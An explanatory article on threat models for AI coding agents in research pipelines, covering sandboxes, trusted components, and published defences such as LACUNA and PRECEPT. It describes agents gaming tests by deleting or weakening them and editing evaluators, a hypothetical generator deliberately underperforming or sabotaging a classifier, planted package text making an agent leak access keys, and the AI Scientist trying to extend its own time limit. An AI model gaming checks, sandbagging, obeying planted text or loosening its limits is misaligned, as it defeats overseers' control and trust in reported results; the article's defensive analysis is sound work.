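# Threat models for AI systems that write and run code in research pipelines

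## What is a threat model, and which parts of an AI research pipeline does it cover?

A threat model is a statement of what a system's builders intend to protect, who or what might do harm, which parts of the system they rely on, and which harms they leave out. Security engineers have long written threat models for banks, hospitals and operating systems. The practice now matters to machine-learning research because some groups let an AI system write code, run it and act on the results with little human review between steps. A research pipeline is the whole chain that sets a task, obtains code for it, runs the code, scores the result, and keeps or discards it.

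Builders need a threat model because security is a negative goal, meaning that certain things must not happen. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, illustrates this with access to a file. To check that Alice can read the file, the designer asks her to try, and she will complain if she fails. To check that an intruder called Lucifer cannot read it, the designer has to find and block every route to the file, and Lucifer has no reason to report one that still works. Designers can't be sure they have listed every route, but they can write down which ones they considered and which they set aside, so that other people can look for gaps.

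### One cycle of a small pipeline

Suppose a laboratory wants a classifier, a program that recognises plant diseases in photographs of leaves. It has 50,000 labelled photographs for training and another 2,000 for testing, whose labels the training code must never see. An AI agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands as well as answer in text) has the job of improving the training script. One cycle of this work runs as follows.

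1. The harness, the ordinary software around the language model, sends it the current script, the last score and any error messages. The model, together with its prompts and tools, is the generator. It may also look up documentation or web pages.
2. The generator returns an edited script.
3. The harness starts the script on a machine with a GPU, the type of chip that does most machine-learning computation. The script runs in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, networks and resources it can reach, and it produces a trained classifier.
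4. The evaluator, a separate program, runs the classifier on the 2,000 test photographs, compares the answers with the hidden labels and reports the percentage correct.
5. If the percentage beats the best so far, the harness keeps the new script; otherwise it restores the old one. The score and the log go into the next prompt, and the cycle starts again, perhaps two hundred times over a weekend.

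In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) rank coding agents on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. The leaf pipeline is at about level 4, where the agent plans, writes and tests code without step-by-step approval and a person checks only the outcome. They say security changes at two points on the scale. From level 3, the agent runs commands, so a flaw can damage a machine as well as a draft. From level 4, a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked it.

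Security engineers call the things worth protecting assets. Here they include the hidden labels, which would spoil the test if leaked, and the score, which determines which script is kept. They also include the credentials (passwords and access keys) on the laboratory's machines, other people's data on the shared GPU machine, and strangers' systems outside the network. Someone can harm an asset by reading it, changing it, or stopping its rightful users from using it. For example, a script that fills the shared disk can stop other people from using it without opening any of their files.

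A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted component to a more trusted one. Jha and colleagues count five in a coding-agent system: between human and agent, agent and model, agent and tools, local machine and cloud, and agent and the wider supply of packages and plug-ins. None of the five singles out the crossing between the code under test and the program that scores it, which is where a research pipeline settles what to keep. In the leaf pipeline the main crossings are these:

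| Crossing | What passes | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outside material to generator | Documentation, web pages, package descriptions | Text in the material redirects the generator |
| Generator to harness | Edited script, commands, requests to install packages | The harness carries out a harmful command with its own permissions |
| Script to GPU machine | Running code | The code reads credentials or other users' files |
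| Classifier to evaluator | A file that holds the trained classifier | Some file formats can carry code, which then runs next to the hidden labels |
| GPU machine to the network | Downloads and uploads | The code interferes with outside systems or sends data away |

Damage at one boundary between parts of the pipeline tends to spread to later steps. If a false score reaches the harness, the harness keeps a bad script, and the next fifty edits build on that script.

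### Sandbox, prompt injection and reward hacking

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) described an early hardware form of the sandbox. A register holds the lowest memory address that a program may use and the number of locations beyond it. The machine checks every memory reference against those two values, and only a supervisor program may change them. Modern sandboxes apply similar limits to files, network connections and computing time. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, recommends running coding agents in containers or virtual machines, with limits on processor, memory and disk use and no outbound network access unless the task needs it. In the leaf pipeline, the sandbox might let the script read the training photographs, write to one folder and access nothing else. If a staff member then copies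 the hidden labels into a folder the script can read, the labels will leak even though the sandbox is working as configured.

Prompt injection happens when an adversary controls text that a model was only meant to read, and the model treats that text as an instruction. Jha and colleagues call it direct when the adversary's text is in the prompt itself, and indirect when it is in something the agent retrieves during the task. These systems are vulnerable because they combine the user's request, retrieved files and tool output into one sequence of text, with no enforced boundary between instructions and data. For example, the generator might look up a package for adjusting the brightness of photographs, find a sentence in its description telling AI agents to print the machine's access keys into the training log, and then write a script that does so. Such sentences are hard to filter out because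 honest package descriptions also contain many instructions, such as how to install the package.

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing the intended task. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?*, following Bruce Schneier, defines a hack as something that a system's rules permit but that its designers neither foresaw nor wanted, like a loophole in a tax code. For example, a new script might find a copy of the test photographs and their labels that an earlier run left in a temporary folder, and build a lookup table from photograph to answer. The evaluator would report 100%, but the classifier would be useless on any leaf it had not already seen. Similar behaviour occurs in ordinary software development. According to OWASP, coding agents get a project's automatic checks to pass by deleting failing tests, weakening what the tests demand, or writing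 tests that confirm the faulty behaviour. All of this happens without an outsider and can be explained without assuming that the model is malicious.

### What goes into the statement

A threat model for the leaf pipeline would begin with the assets just listed and then name the adversary. LibreTexts reserves that word for someone who breaks into a system intentionally, but counts unintended mistakes by legitimate users among the threats a designer must consider. A pipeline needs this wider reading, since a script that deletes the wrong folder does the same damage whatever lay behind it. Jha and colleagues list five classes of adversary:

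- outsiders who plant text for the agent to read
- insiders who misuse their access, or whose accounts someone has taken over
- the agent itself
- whoever controls an outside service that the agent uses
- attackers in the supply chain, who tamper with the model, its training data or the packages it installs

Their class for the agent includes both agents that an outsider has manipulated and agents whose own decisions are unreliable. That is too coarse for a threat model, because a laboratory can reduce manipulation by controlling what the agent reads, but this does little to prevent the agent's own mistakes.

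The threat model next describes the adversary's abilities. In the leaf pipeline, the adversary can put any code into the script, run it for as long as the harness allows, and see a score after every cycle. The laboratory should also write down whether the adversary can read the evaluator's source code, because this makes a large difference. The threat model then lists the trusted components, which must work correctly for the protection to hold. The last part lists the exclusions, which might include faults in the GPU hardware, dishonest staff, and tampering with the language model before its supplier delivered it. Excluded harms are no less likely to happen, but listing them shows readers that they are part of the residual risk, the harm that remains possible after all the controls.

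What a threat model covers depends on what people mean by "the system". Anderson lists six usages, ranging from a single product or component, through the operating system and applications, to the whole arrangement with its staff, managers and outside users. He reports many cases of equipment advertised or certified as secure on the basis of its hardware alone that failed once people used it in an unexpected way. The claim that "the sandbox is secure" uses a narrow meaning. If a threat model for a research pipeline is about whether the score can be trusted, it needs the widest meaning, which includes the staff member who copied the labels into the wrong folder.

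### Trusted and trustworthy

Anderson uses the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition of a trusted component, which is one whose failure can break the security policy. A trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In his example, an NSA employee sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat without authorisation. The employee is trusted, because the agency's secrets depend on him, but he is not trustworthy. In the leaf pipeline, the evaluator is trusted even if nobody has tested it, because a wrong score leads directly to a wrong choice of script.

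The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a stated protection to hold. For the leaf pipeline, it includes the harness, the sandbox, the operating system under the sandbox, the evaluator, the storage that holds the labels, and the accounts of everyone who can change any of these. The generator and its scripts should stay outside the base, so that the labels remain hidden whatever a script does. A laboratory that asks the generator to write the evaluator too has moved the generator into the base. OWASP likewise says that a test suite gives no independent assurance if it comes from the agent that wrote the code.

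Whether something belongs to the trusted computing base also depends on which protection is at stake. A mislabelled test photograph makes the score wrong but doesn't reveal the labels, so the people who labelled the leaves belong to the base for the score's accuracy but not for the labels' secrecy. LibreTexts warns that there is no systematic procedure for deciding what belongs. A program that runs with full administrator rights almost certainly does, but a program with ordinary rights may too if it decides who gets access to what.

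A small base is better than a large one because each component that a protection relies on is one more thing that can fail. Suppose a protection needs *n* components to work, and each works throughout a year with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all of them work throughout the year is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.99, this is about 0.95 for five components and about 0.82 for twenty. Real components do not fail independently, and an adversary who searches for the weakest one makes failure more likely than the formula suggests, but relying on more components still increases the risk.

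If an intruder has to get through two barriers that each fail with probability 0.01, the chance of getting through both is 0.0001, assuming they fail independently. Adding a second sandbox around the first can therefore reduce the risk, while adding a log-processing service that holds a copy of the labels can only increase it.

### Where the ideas come from

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote for the time-sharing computers of the 1970s, which many people used at once. They thought the biggest complication was that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user. No method existed for building a large system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles, which they described as warnings rather than absolute rules. Several apply to the leaf pipeline almost word for word. Least privilege means that every program gets only the permissions its job requires, so the training script has no access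 keys. Fail-safe defaults deny access unless someone grants it. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and economy of mechanism means keeping the protective parts small enough to inspect line by line. Separation of privilege requires two independent keys, even where one would be more convenient. The other three are open design, few shared mechanisms, and controls that people find easy to use correctly.

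Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that the principles of least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard practice, but simplicity and complete mediation had not caught on. A small trusted computing base depends on the latter two.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, is about how far down this reliance goes. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into the binary form that a machine runs. Thompson altered the C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password known to him. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added another alteration that recognised when the compiler was compiling itself and put both alterations back in. He could then compile once, install the result, and delete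 both alterations from the source. The source of the login program and the compiler would then be clean, but each new compilation would still reproduce the back door.

Thompson's moral was that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this would stop anyone from using a computer, and a PhD dissertation has since described a countermeasure to his attack. The lasting lesson is that reviewing a program does not cover the software it depends on. A researcher who reads every line of the leaf script still relies on libraries, the compiler that built them, and a GPU driver that they have not read. The language model that generates the script adds a problem that Thompson's case lacked, because the model has no source text in which a reviewer could even look for planted lines.

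Many teams draw up a threat model by answering four questions that Adam Shostack, formerly of Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) has a team ask, in order, what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did a good job. He argues that the plain wording of the second question widens the range of answers and avoids disputes over what counts as a threat. This suits a pipeline in which an honest error and an attack can look the same. In answer to the third question, a team may fix the problem, remove the risky feature, pass the risk to someone else, or accept it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* words the last question as whether the team did "a good enough job". Shostack grants that this helps beginners, but thinks it draws attention away from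 whether the work improves over the years.

### An author who is neither colleague nor intruder

Traditional threat models classify people by their relation to the system. A colleague who writes a training script has a name, an employer and a reputation to lose, and can later explain why a line is there. An outside attacker starts with no access, so defenders can treat any access as a breach. An AI code generator fits neither description, because the pipeline cannot work unless it has permissions, yet it isn't accountable in the way an employee is. OWASP's advice that every AI-written change should have a human owner is an attempt to make an accountable person responsible for the code again.

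The closest older category is the insider threat, which LibreTexts calls difficult to defend against because the insider's actions look legitimate. The comparison is limited because defenders usually have some idea of what a disgruntled employee wants, but they must choose what to assume about an AI system that writes code. The controls a pipeline needs depend on whether they assume that the system makes mistakes, that outsiders can steer it, that it pursues a high score by unintended means, that it deliberately works against its operators, or that someone corrupted it before use.

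Unlike most insiders, the generator also receives a score after every attempt. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that normal use rarely reveals flaws that open an unwanted path, because users seldom try such paths. The leaf pipeline tries two hundred variations in a weekend and keeps whichever scores highest. If one happens to find a readable copy of the labels, its score jumps, and the harness keeps it as the best script so far.

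Selecting the highest score can distort the result even when there is no flaw to find. Suppose all two hundred scripts produce classifiers with a true accuracy of exactly 90%. On 2,000 test photographs, each measured score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 2000), or about 0.67 percentage points. The highest of two hundred independent scores would typically be about 2.7 standard errors above the average, so the winner would score nearly 92%. In practice the effect is smaller, because the classifiers are tested on the same photographs and make many of the same mistakes. Part of the reported gain would still come from choosing the maximum, not from any improvement in recognising diseased leaves.

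## What does it mean to trust or distrust the generator?

A laboratory trusts its generator for some purpose if a failure by the generator would defeat that purpose. It distrusts the generator if it arranges to achieve the purpose even when the generator fails. The five assumptions below distinguish the kinds of failure it might prepare for. They are working assumptions about behaviour, so a laboratory can adopt any of them without taking a view on what, if anything, the model wants.

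### Five assumptions about the generator

| Assumption | Behaviour it adds | What the designers still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | The generator makes mistakes, including destructive ones and false reports about its own work | It attempts the task as set, and its mistakes serve nobody's plan |
| Manipulable | An outsider's text can take the place of the operators' instructions | Without such text, it does nothing worse than err |
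| Score-seeking | It raises the measured score by means that do not serve the task | It does no harm that leaves the score unchanged, except by mistake |
| Adversarial | It works against its operators on purpose, and may plan over many cycles and hide what it does | It cannot exceed its permissions and abilities |
| Compromised | It contains behaviour that someone planted in the model, its prompts or its tools before use | The alteration stops at the generator, so the harness and evaluator are as their builders left them |

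If the leaf pipeline's generator is unreliable, it might confuse two folder names and write a clean-up step that deletes a colleague's data, or report that it has tested a change when it has not. Such mistakes can do as much damage as an attack, but they aren't aimed at the gaps in a barrier, so even an imperfect barrier will stop many of them.

If the generator can be manipulated, harm also depends on an outsider who can place text where the generator will read it. For example, the generator must read a package description that the outsider planted before it will write a script that prints the access keys.

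A score-seeking generator would use the leftover test labels in the temporary folder and ignore a file of access keys next to them, unless the keys opened storage holding more labels. An adversarial generator might pursue a goal that barely affects the score. It could deliver a classifier that is right 91% of the time but labels cases of one disease as healthy, or submit weak scripts all weekend so that the laboratory abandons a promising method.

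A compromised generator may do any of these things, but for a purpose chosen by whoever altered it, and the behaviour may stay dormant until a trigger appears, such as a certain word in a file name. Some projects explicitly exclude this case. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of autonomous agents, counts the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) among its trusted components and puts weight poisoning out of scope.

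It can be hard to tell a manipulable generator from a compromised one. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), the adversary cannot change the model or the harness, but one of the four attack scenarios begins with an already contaminated memory. In the leaf pipeline, the contamination might be a planted line in the notes that the harness loads into every prompt. One practical test is which repair works. The laboratory can treat the case as manipulation if deleting the notes restores normal behaviour, but if it has to replace the model or one of its tools, the generator was compromised.

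These assumptions are not cumulative. A manipulable model can be entirely honest, and a score-seeking one may ignore planted instructions because obeying them would not raise its score. The controls are not cumulative either. Cutting off web access closes many routes for an outsider, but the leftover labels are still there. Moving those labels to another machine prevents the lookup table but doesn't protect the access keys.

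A protection that holds for every script the generator could submit would cover mistakes, manipulation and malice. However, such protection often requires a lot of resources, and it covers only the harms that designers can block by limiting what a script can reach. Designers who assume the worst about the generator also cannot rely on measures that need its cooperation, such as asking it to report problems.

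### Trust is always for a purpose

"We trust the model" leaves out what the laboratory trusts the model to do. The laboratory might rely on its generator to keep unpublished photographs confidential, perhaps because the supplier has agreed not to retain them. The laboratory can still have the evaluator measure a new script's score rather than accept the generator's claim that it scored 94%.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks model-written code before running it. In one example, a user wants an AI agent to analyse a confidential contract. A model hosted elsewhere plans the analysis without seeing the text, and a model on the user's device reads it. Zhao and colleagues call the local model trusted, yet the compiler still checks the code it writes and rejects anything that could send the contract elsewhere. The user therefore trusts the local model to see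 the contract, but not to write harmless code.

Designers can treat a component as untrusted without believing it is malicious. Zhao and colleagues list the model as untrusted while allowing that it may be honest and well-intentioned. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) treats the output of an agent's tools as untrusted because the agent does not fully control the environment that produced it. Most of that output may be harmless, but the designers cannot rely on this. Similarly, a laboratory could run a colleague's training script in a sandbox without suspecting the colleague of malice.

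### The cryptographers' classes of adversary

Cryptographers have names for different kinds of untrusted parties. A semi-honest party follows the agreed protocol but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way. The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing research and covers arbitrary misbehaviour, whether caused by a fault or an attack.

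The semi-honest class fits badly because it assumes a protocol that specifies what each party must do, while an instruction to improve the training script leaves nearly everything open. A generator that reads leftover labels may have broken no stated rule, yet the score is worthless. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar-sounding phrase, "honest but vulnerable", with a different meaning. It describes an agent that does not set out to violate its user's goals, although planted text can make it do so.

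The malicious class from cryptography covers adversarial generators well enough, but it does not separate harm that requires text from an outsider from harm that the generator would cause without it. Controlling the inputs would help only with the former. Cryptographic proofs also usually assume a limit on the adversary's computing power. A generator is limited by its permissions and its skill, and nobody can specify its skill as precisely.

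*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) divides Byzantine agents into two groups. Faulty agents follow the protocol but give wrong answers because of internal errors, limited ability or uncertainty, while adversarial agents depart from the protocol. The other agents cannot tell the two groups apart. The term "Byzantine" is therefore useful to a designer who wants protection against both, but of little help to someone who has to remove the cause.

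The standard defences against Byzantine faults fit even less well. They rely on redundancy, and the classic result for messages without signatures requires more than two-thirds of the participants to work correctly. A pipeline with one generator has no such redundancy. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the classical methods also assume deterministic, verifiable behaviour and a fixed, known number of faulty agents. Two sound copies of a language model can write different scripts for the same task, so disagreement between them is weak evidence of a fault. Copies that share a blind spot can also all be wrong at once.

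### LACUNA: a compiler that ignores the author's motives

Zhao and colleagues describe the model as potentially Byzantine, meaning that it may behave arbitrarily or even maliciously. In LACUNA, a Scala program contains gaps, each with a plain-language request and a type, which specifies the kind of result the surrounding code expects, such as a whole number or a list of names. When the program reaches a gap, the model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks that code against the surrounding program before any of it runs. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again. The trusted components are the compiler, the runtime that executes the code, and the program that contains the gap.

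The threat model begins with model error. In one example, a program prompts the model to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a whole number. The model's code subtracts the 50 but returns text. The compiler rejects the whole snippet for this type error before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100. A system that checked the type only while running the code would have changed the balance before it found the error.

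Checking the type of a result does not limit which files or networks the code can reach, so LACUNA also uses capabilities, which are program values that authorise a particular action, such as reading a file or opening a network connection. Code cannot forge a capability and can use only those that the surrounding program makes available at the gap. Capture checking, an optional part of the compiler, records which capabilities each value can reach. If a gap has permission to read files during one step, and the model returns a function that would keep reading files after that step, the compiler rejects the code because the capability would outlive its scope.

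The compiler's checks work for a hostile model as well as an honest one because they depend only on the code and what it can access, not on who wrote the code or why. Code that passes can do only what its scope allows, whether the model made a mistake, followed a planted instruction or was hostile.

The argument holds only if the compiler is sound and capture checking, which is still experimental, is switched on. Scala's safe mode must also block reflection, which looks up parts of a program by name while it runs, and the launching of outside programs, because both bypass capabilities. Finally, the developer must grant each gap only the permissions it needs, since the checks do not stop a model from misusing a permission that the task requires.

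Zhao and colleagues tested the capability checks with AgentDojo, a collection of tasks in which planted text tries to redirect an agent. Attacks succeeded in 7 of 949 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 949 with o4-mini, both models from 2025. The results table compares LACUNA only with other defended systems, so readers can't tell how many attacks the models would have resisted without a defense. The trials also tested only manipulation, so the claim about a deliberately hostile model rests on the reasoning about the compiler.

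The checks can make an agent less useful. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls, though Zhao and colleagues describe the results as "on par". They also acknowledge that code with the right type can be wrong. If someone left the test labels among the training photographs, a lookup table of those labels would pass the compiler's checks because it has the same type as a classifier.

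### PRECEPT: an agent that means well

Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) take a much more favourable view of the agent in *PRECEPT*, a method for improving the security of code that agents write. They assume that the agent means to meet its requirements and that every vulnerability is the agent's own error. The agent may lack the relevant knowledge, overlook it, misapply it, or apply it so strictly that the program rejects valid input. The attacker in their threat model exploits the finished software after its release. They trust the tasks, tests, recorded results and learning process, and they rule out changing the tests to improve a score.

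Their first experiment supports the view that agents can write secure code but do so inconsistently. In 14 task sequences, three coding agents saw failing security tests for their own code and repaired it in 85.7% of cases. In a new session, they introduced the same type of vulnerability in 26.7% of runs, almost as often as agents that had never seen the earlier failure (27.5%). PRECEPT gives the agent a library of security principles, revises it after failures, and keeps a revision only if fresh runs meet a statistical criterion. With the library, recurrence fell to 11.5%. These were short Python tasks, and all three agents ran on the same model. On tasks from real software projects, no library made a significant difference.

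Scores could still mislead even when the agent was assumed to have good intentions. Code that rejects every input passes the security tests, and an early library written by a model led the agent to reject valid input. Guo and colleagues therefore count a run as successful only if the code also performs its ordinary function. As with the leaf pipeline's two hundred scripts, selection can favour whatever suits the tests even if the agent is not trying to raise its score. Guo and colleagues accept that a library could come to fit the tests without making code secure in general. They reduce this risk by evaluating the library on groups of tasks that the learning process never used.

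Their results also assume that nobody tampers with the trusted parts. Guo and colleagues describe how a contributor could supply tasks whose tests reward insecure code, so that a harmful revision meets the acceptance criterion. Text planted in a test input might also add a narrow exception to an otherwise useful principle. They propose defences, such as requiring improvement on tasks from different contributors, but have not yet tested them.

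LACUNA and PRECEPT differ largely because they protect different things. LACUNA protects a machine and its data from the code that runs there, so it does not need to determine why the code is harmful. PRECEPT is meant to protect the people who will later use the code, so it needs reliable tests of whether the code behaves correctly. LACUNA's compiler check would not find every vulnerability that matters to those users, and PRECEPT's library of principles would not confine a hostile agent.

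### An agent that corrects its evaluator

Suppose some disease names in the hidden label file end with a stray space, so the evaluator marks 60 correct answers as wrong. The generator works out the cause from the error messages and edits the evaluator to ignore the space. The score rises by three percentage points and becomes more accurate. Researchers disagree about whether an edit like this counts as reward hacking.

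In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models nine programming problems with defective checkers or test data. She counted any edit to a test file as reward hacking, even if the submitted solution was correct. The main experiment produced 95 such edits, and in 70 runs the agent both edited a test file and submitted a correct solution. Most of these edits would not count as reward hacking under a definition based on whether the solution was correct.

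Other definitions leave more room for legitimate changes. *FrogNano* (2026), on the training of a small coding agent, excludes from its definition test updates that match the behaviour of a correct fix. It also separates intent from effect, so an edit that the harness later overwrites counts as an ineffective attempt. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists changes to tests and expected outputs as tampering, but warns that changes to a test harness can also be legitimate compatibility work. In an example from *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an agent wrote all seven tests that a task requested but put them in the wrong file. The resulting pass was unearned, but that alone did not establish reward hacking.

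The laboratory can forbid the generator from editing the leaf evaluator without knowing why it made the edit. A generator that can rewrite the evaluator is part of the trusted computing base, even if this particular change was right, and an unreliable generator will sometimes "fix" a bug that does not exist. The motive matters more for predicting what the generator will do next. The laboratory could investigate it by planting some evaluator bugs that count wrong answers as right and others that count right answers as wrong. An honest generator that noticed them should report both kinds, while a score-seeking one would have reason to report only the kind that lowers its score.

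The generator also needs an acceptable way to raise the problem. When Gomez gave agents a reporting tool and a written policy against gaming the tests, the share of runs with reward hacking fell from 23.6% to 5.3%. Across all conditions with the tool, 153 of 154 reports named the real defect. The prompts also told agents that reporting was preferable to gaming the tests, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the instruction.

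### An honest model that follows an outsider's orders

If the generator obeys the planted package description, the log contains a script that prints the laboratory's access keys. A malicious generator could have written the same script. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalizes this overlap by letting the attacker decide which content the model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys. The model may then use anything in its memory, including secrets, to carry out the instruction. During such an attack, an honest model can do whatever its permissions allow.

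The cases differ in what causes the behaviour, so the laboratory can remove the suspicious text and run the same task several times. If the key-printing script never appears again, manipulation is the more likely explanation. The test is imperfect because an adversarial generator might use the planted text as cover, and a compromised one might respond to it as a trigger.

Gao and colleagues' system uses the model's attention, the internal weights that link each output to parts of the input, to find the passage that guided a tool call. It then checks whether the source of that passage had enough authority for the call. For example, a file deletion may be allowed if the request came from a user, but not if it came from a package description. In their tests, the system caught 93.4% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. It needs access to the model's internals, which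 a laboratory that rents a model usually lacks. It also relies on the agent being honest. If a model acts on a plan of its own, there may be no outside passage to find, and the system will not classify the call as malicious.

### A reviewer that is a copy of the generator

Many teams would have a second AI model review the generator's scripts, and the easiest choice is another copy of the same model. A fresh copy may have some advantage over self-review. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models could correct the same errors in their own output and in text presented as coming from outside. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors came from outside. Most of the models tested were older ones that did not reason at length before answering.

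*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a much smaller benefit from reviewing in a new session. The study used 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors, and scored reviews on F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. The same model scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original session, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In Song's data, different models found somewhat different errors. The findings of two reviews overlapped by 52.2% when the same model did both, and by 37–46% when different models did. One review by each of two models caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the generator's own model. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. The records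 for the same-model reviews lack the raw model output, which makes them harder to verify.

Using a second model from another company does not guarantee independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability rises. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a panel of judges, however large, cannot by itself identify an error that all its members endorse.

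Suppose 30% of a generator's faults cannot be detected by any copy of it, and each review by a copy has a 0.5 probability of finding each remaining fault. After *k* independent reviews, the expected share of faults still undetected is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5ᵏ. One review leaves 65%, two leave 47.5%, and ten still leave just over 30%.

Using a second copy of the model to review the generator's code is most useful against random mistakes. Text planted in a code comment may steer the reviewer as well as the generator. If someone altered the model before delivery, both copies contain the alteration, much as Thompson's altered compiler inserted its back door into each new version of the compiler it built.

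In PRECEPT, Guo and colleagues limit what copies of the coding agent's model can decide. The copies run as separate agents that analyse failures and draft revisions to the library. They can reject a revision that meets the acceptance criterion, but they cannot accept one that fails it. A revision therefore has to pass the tests even if every copy overlooks the same fault.

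## How do projects state their trust assumptions in practice?

The simplest statement of trust assumptions in these pipelines is a warning a few sentences long. OpenAI published it in 2021, and later projects copied or adapted it. More detailed statements name an adversary, list what they exclude and describe the controls.

### A warning that outlived its models

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on public code. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with tests. Scoring an answer required running it, which they saw as a security risk because the intent behind public programs is unknown and generated programs are often wrong.

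Their sandbox was meant to stop programs from modifying the host machine or network, staying there after the test, reaching sensitive resources, or sending data out. They ran the programs in gVisor, a container system that imitates the host's resources instead of sharing them. Firewall rules blocked every connection the experiment did not need.

Other users of the benchmark had to supply their own sandbox. In the README for *human-eval*, OpenAI describes the program as running "untrusted model-generated code" and urges people to run it only inside a robust sandbox. OpenAI also disabled the line that executes the code, so users have to edit the file first. A comment beside that line says the code is "highly unlikely" to do something overtly malicious "in response to this test suite", but may act destructively because the model lacks capability or alignment. Later projects adopted this estimate.

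The warning covers an unreliable model and describes an adversarial one as unlikely. It gives no evidence for that estimate, but the estimate had a narrow scope in 2021, when Codex wrote single functions, had no tools, and received no score it could use in another attempt.

Hugging Face's *code eval*, a component for scoring generated code, repeats the warning almost word for word, but its users supply both the programs and the tests, so "this test suite" could be any tests. The component also replaces the disabled line with a setting. It stops with an error until the user sets HF_ALLOW_CODE_EVAL to 1, and the error message contains both the warning and the instruction for changing the setting. This works if a person reads the message. In the leaf pipeline, the harness would put the error into the next prompt, and the generator could change the setting without anyone considering the risk.

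*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same estimate for a system with far more freedom, a coding agent that edits its own source code. That code consists of the prompts, tools and workflow around a fixed language model. Each new version is tested on coding tasks, and versions that can still edit code join an archive from which the system picks parents for the next round. Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agent has a command shell and reads its own test logs before it proposes a change.

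The README for the *Darwin Gödel Machine* adds a condition to the estimate, calling malicious actions highly unlikely "under our current settings and with the models we use". This is better in one respect, because it ties the estimate to settings and models, which can change. But the warning does not name the models, which the paper identifies as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, so someone who connects a newer model to the code cannot tell from the warning whether the estimate still holds.

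*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also made the procedure for proposing changes editable. The tests stayed outside the editable program, as did the selection of parents in the main experiments. The project's README has the same warning word for word, although the models had changed. According to *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), which reran the system, the original experiments used Claude Sonnet 3.5 for one benchmark and Sonnet 4.5 for the others.

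Both teams report that they used sandboxes and human oversight, so they did not rely on the estimate alone, but no version of the warning cites a test, gives a number or sets a date for review. "Highly unlikely" is also hard to apply to a system that runs thousands of programs, because the warning gives no rate per program. A guide to HyperAgents, hosted by the documentation company Mintlify, is more open about the limits of its assumptions. It describes the models as well aligned but concedes that assurances about alignment are weakest over many generations of self-modification. It also states that the container is not a complete boundary, because code inside it could still make network requests.

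The warning also covers only damage to the host and network. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* reports an accidental leak of the answer key in both self-modifying systems, which had to be patched before the new experiments. A user who followed the warning exactly would have protected the machine but could still have gotten a false score.

Designers do not need to estimate how likely a model is to be malicious if they test their sandbox against malicious code. *SandboxEval* (2025) considers the possibility that a malicious developer trained the model to insert harmful code. Its tests measure what a sandbox prevents when a model is instructed to write malicious programs.

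### The AI Scientist and its time limit

In 2024, a team from the company Sakana AI and the universities of Oxford and British Columbia released the AI Scientist. It proposes ideas for machine-learning research, writes and runs the experiments, and drafts a paper about the results. In *The AI Scientist* (2024), the team admitted to "minimal direct sandboxing" and described several consequences:

- One experiment relaunched itself, and Python processes multiplied until a person intervened.
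- Another saved a copy of its progress after every training update and took up nearly a terabyte of storage.
- Some experiments ran past the time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.
- The system occasionally imported unfamiliar software libraries.

The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the model had bypassed its restraints. But Chris Lu, the paper's lead author, told the site that the prompts had never mentioned the two-hour limit. If so, the model saw only an unexplained failure, and changing the timeout was a natural attempt to debug it. The episode therefore fits an unreliable generator at least as well as an adversarial one.

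The controls matter more here than the motive. Lu said the attempts to extend the timeout failed, which suggests that something outside the edited file enforced the timeout. But the relaunches worked, apparently because nothing capped the number of processes.

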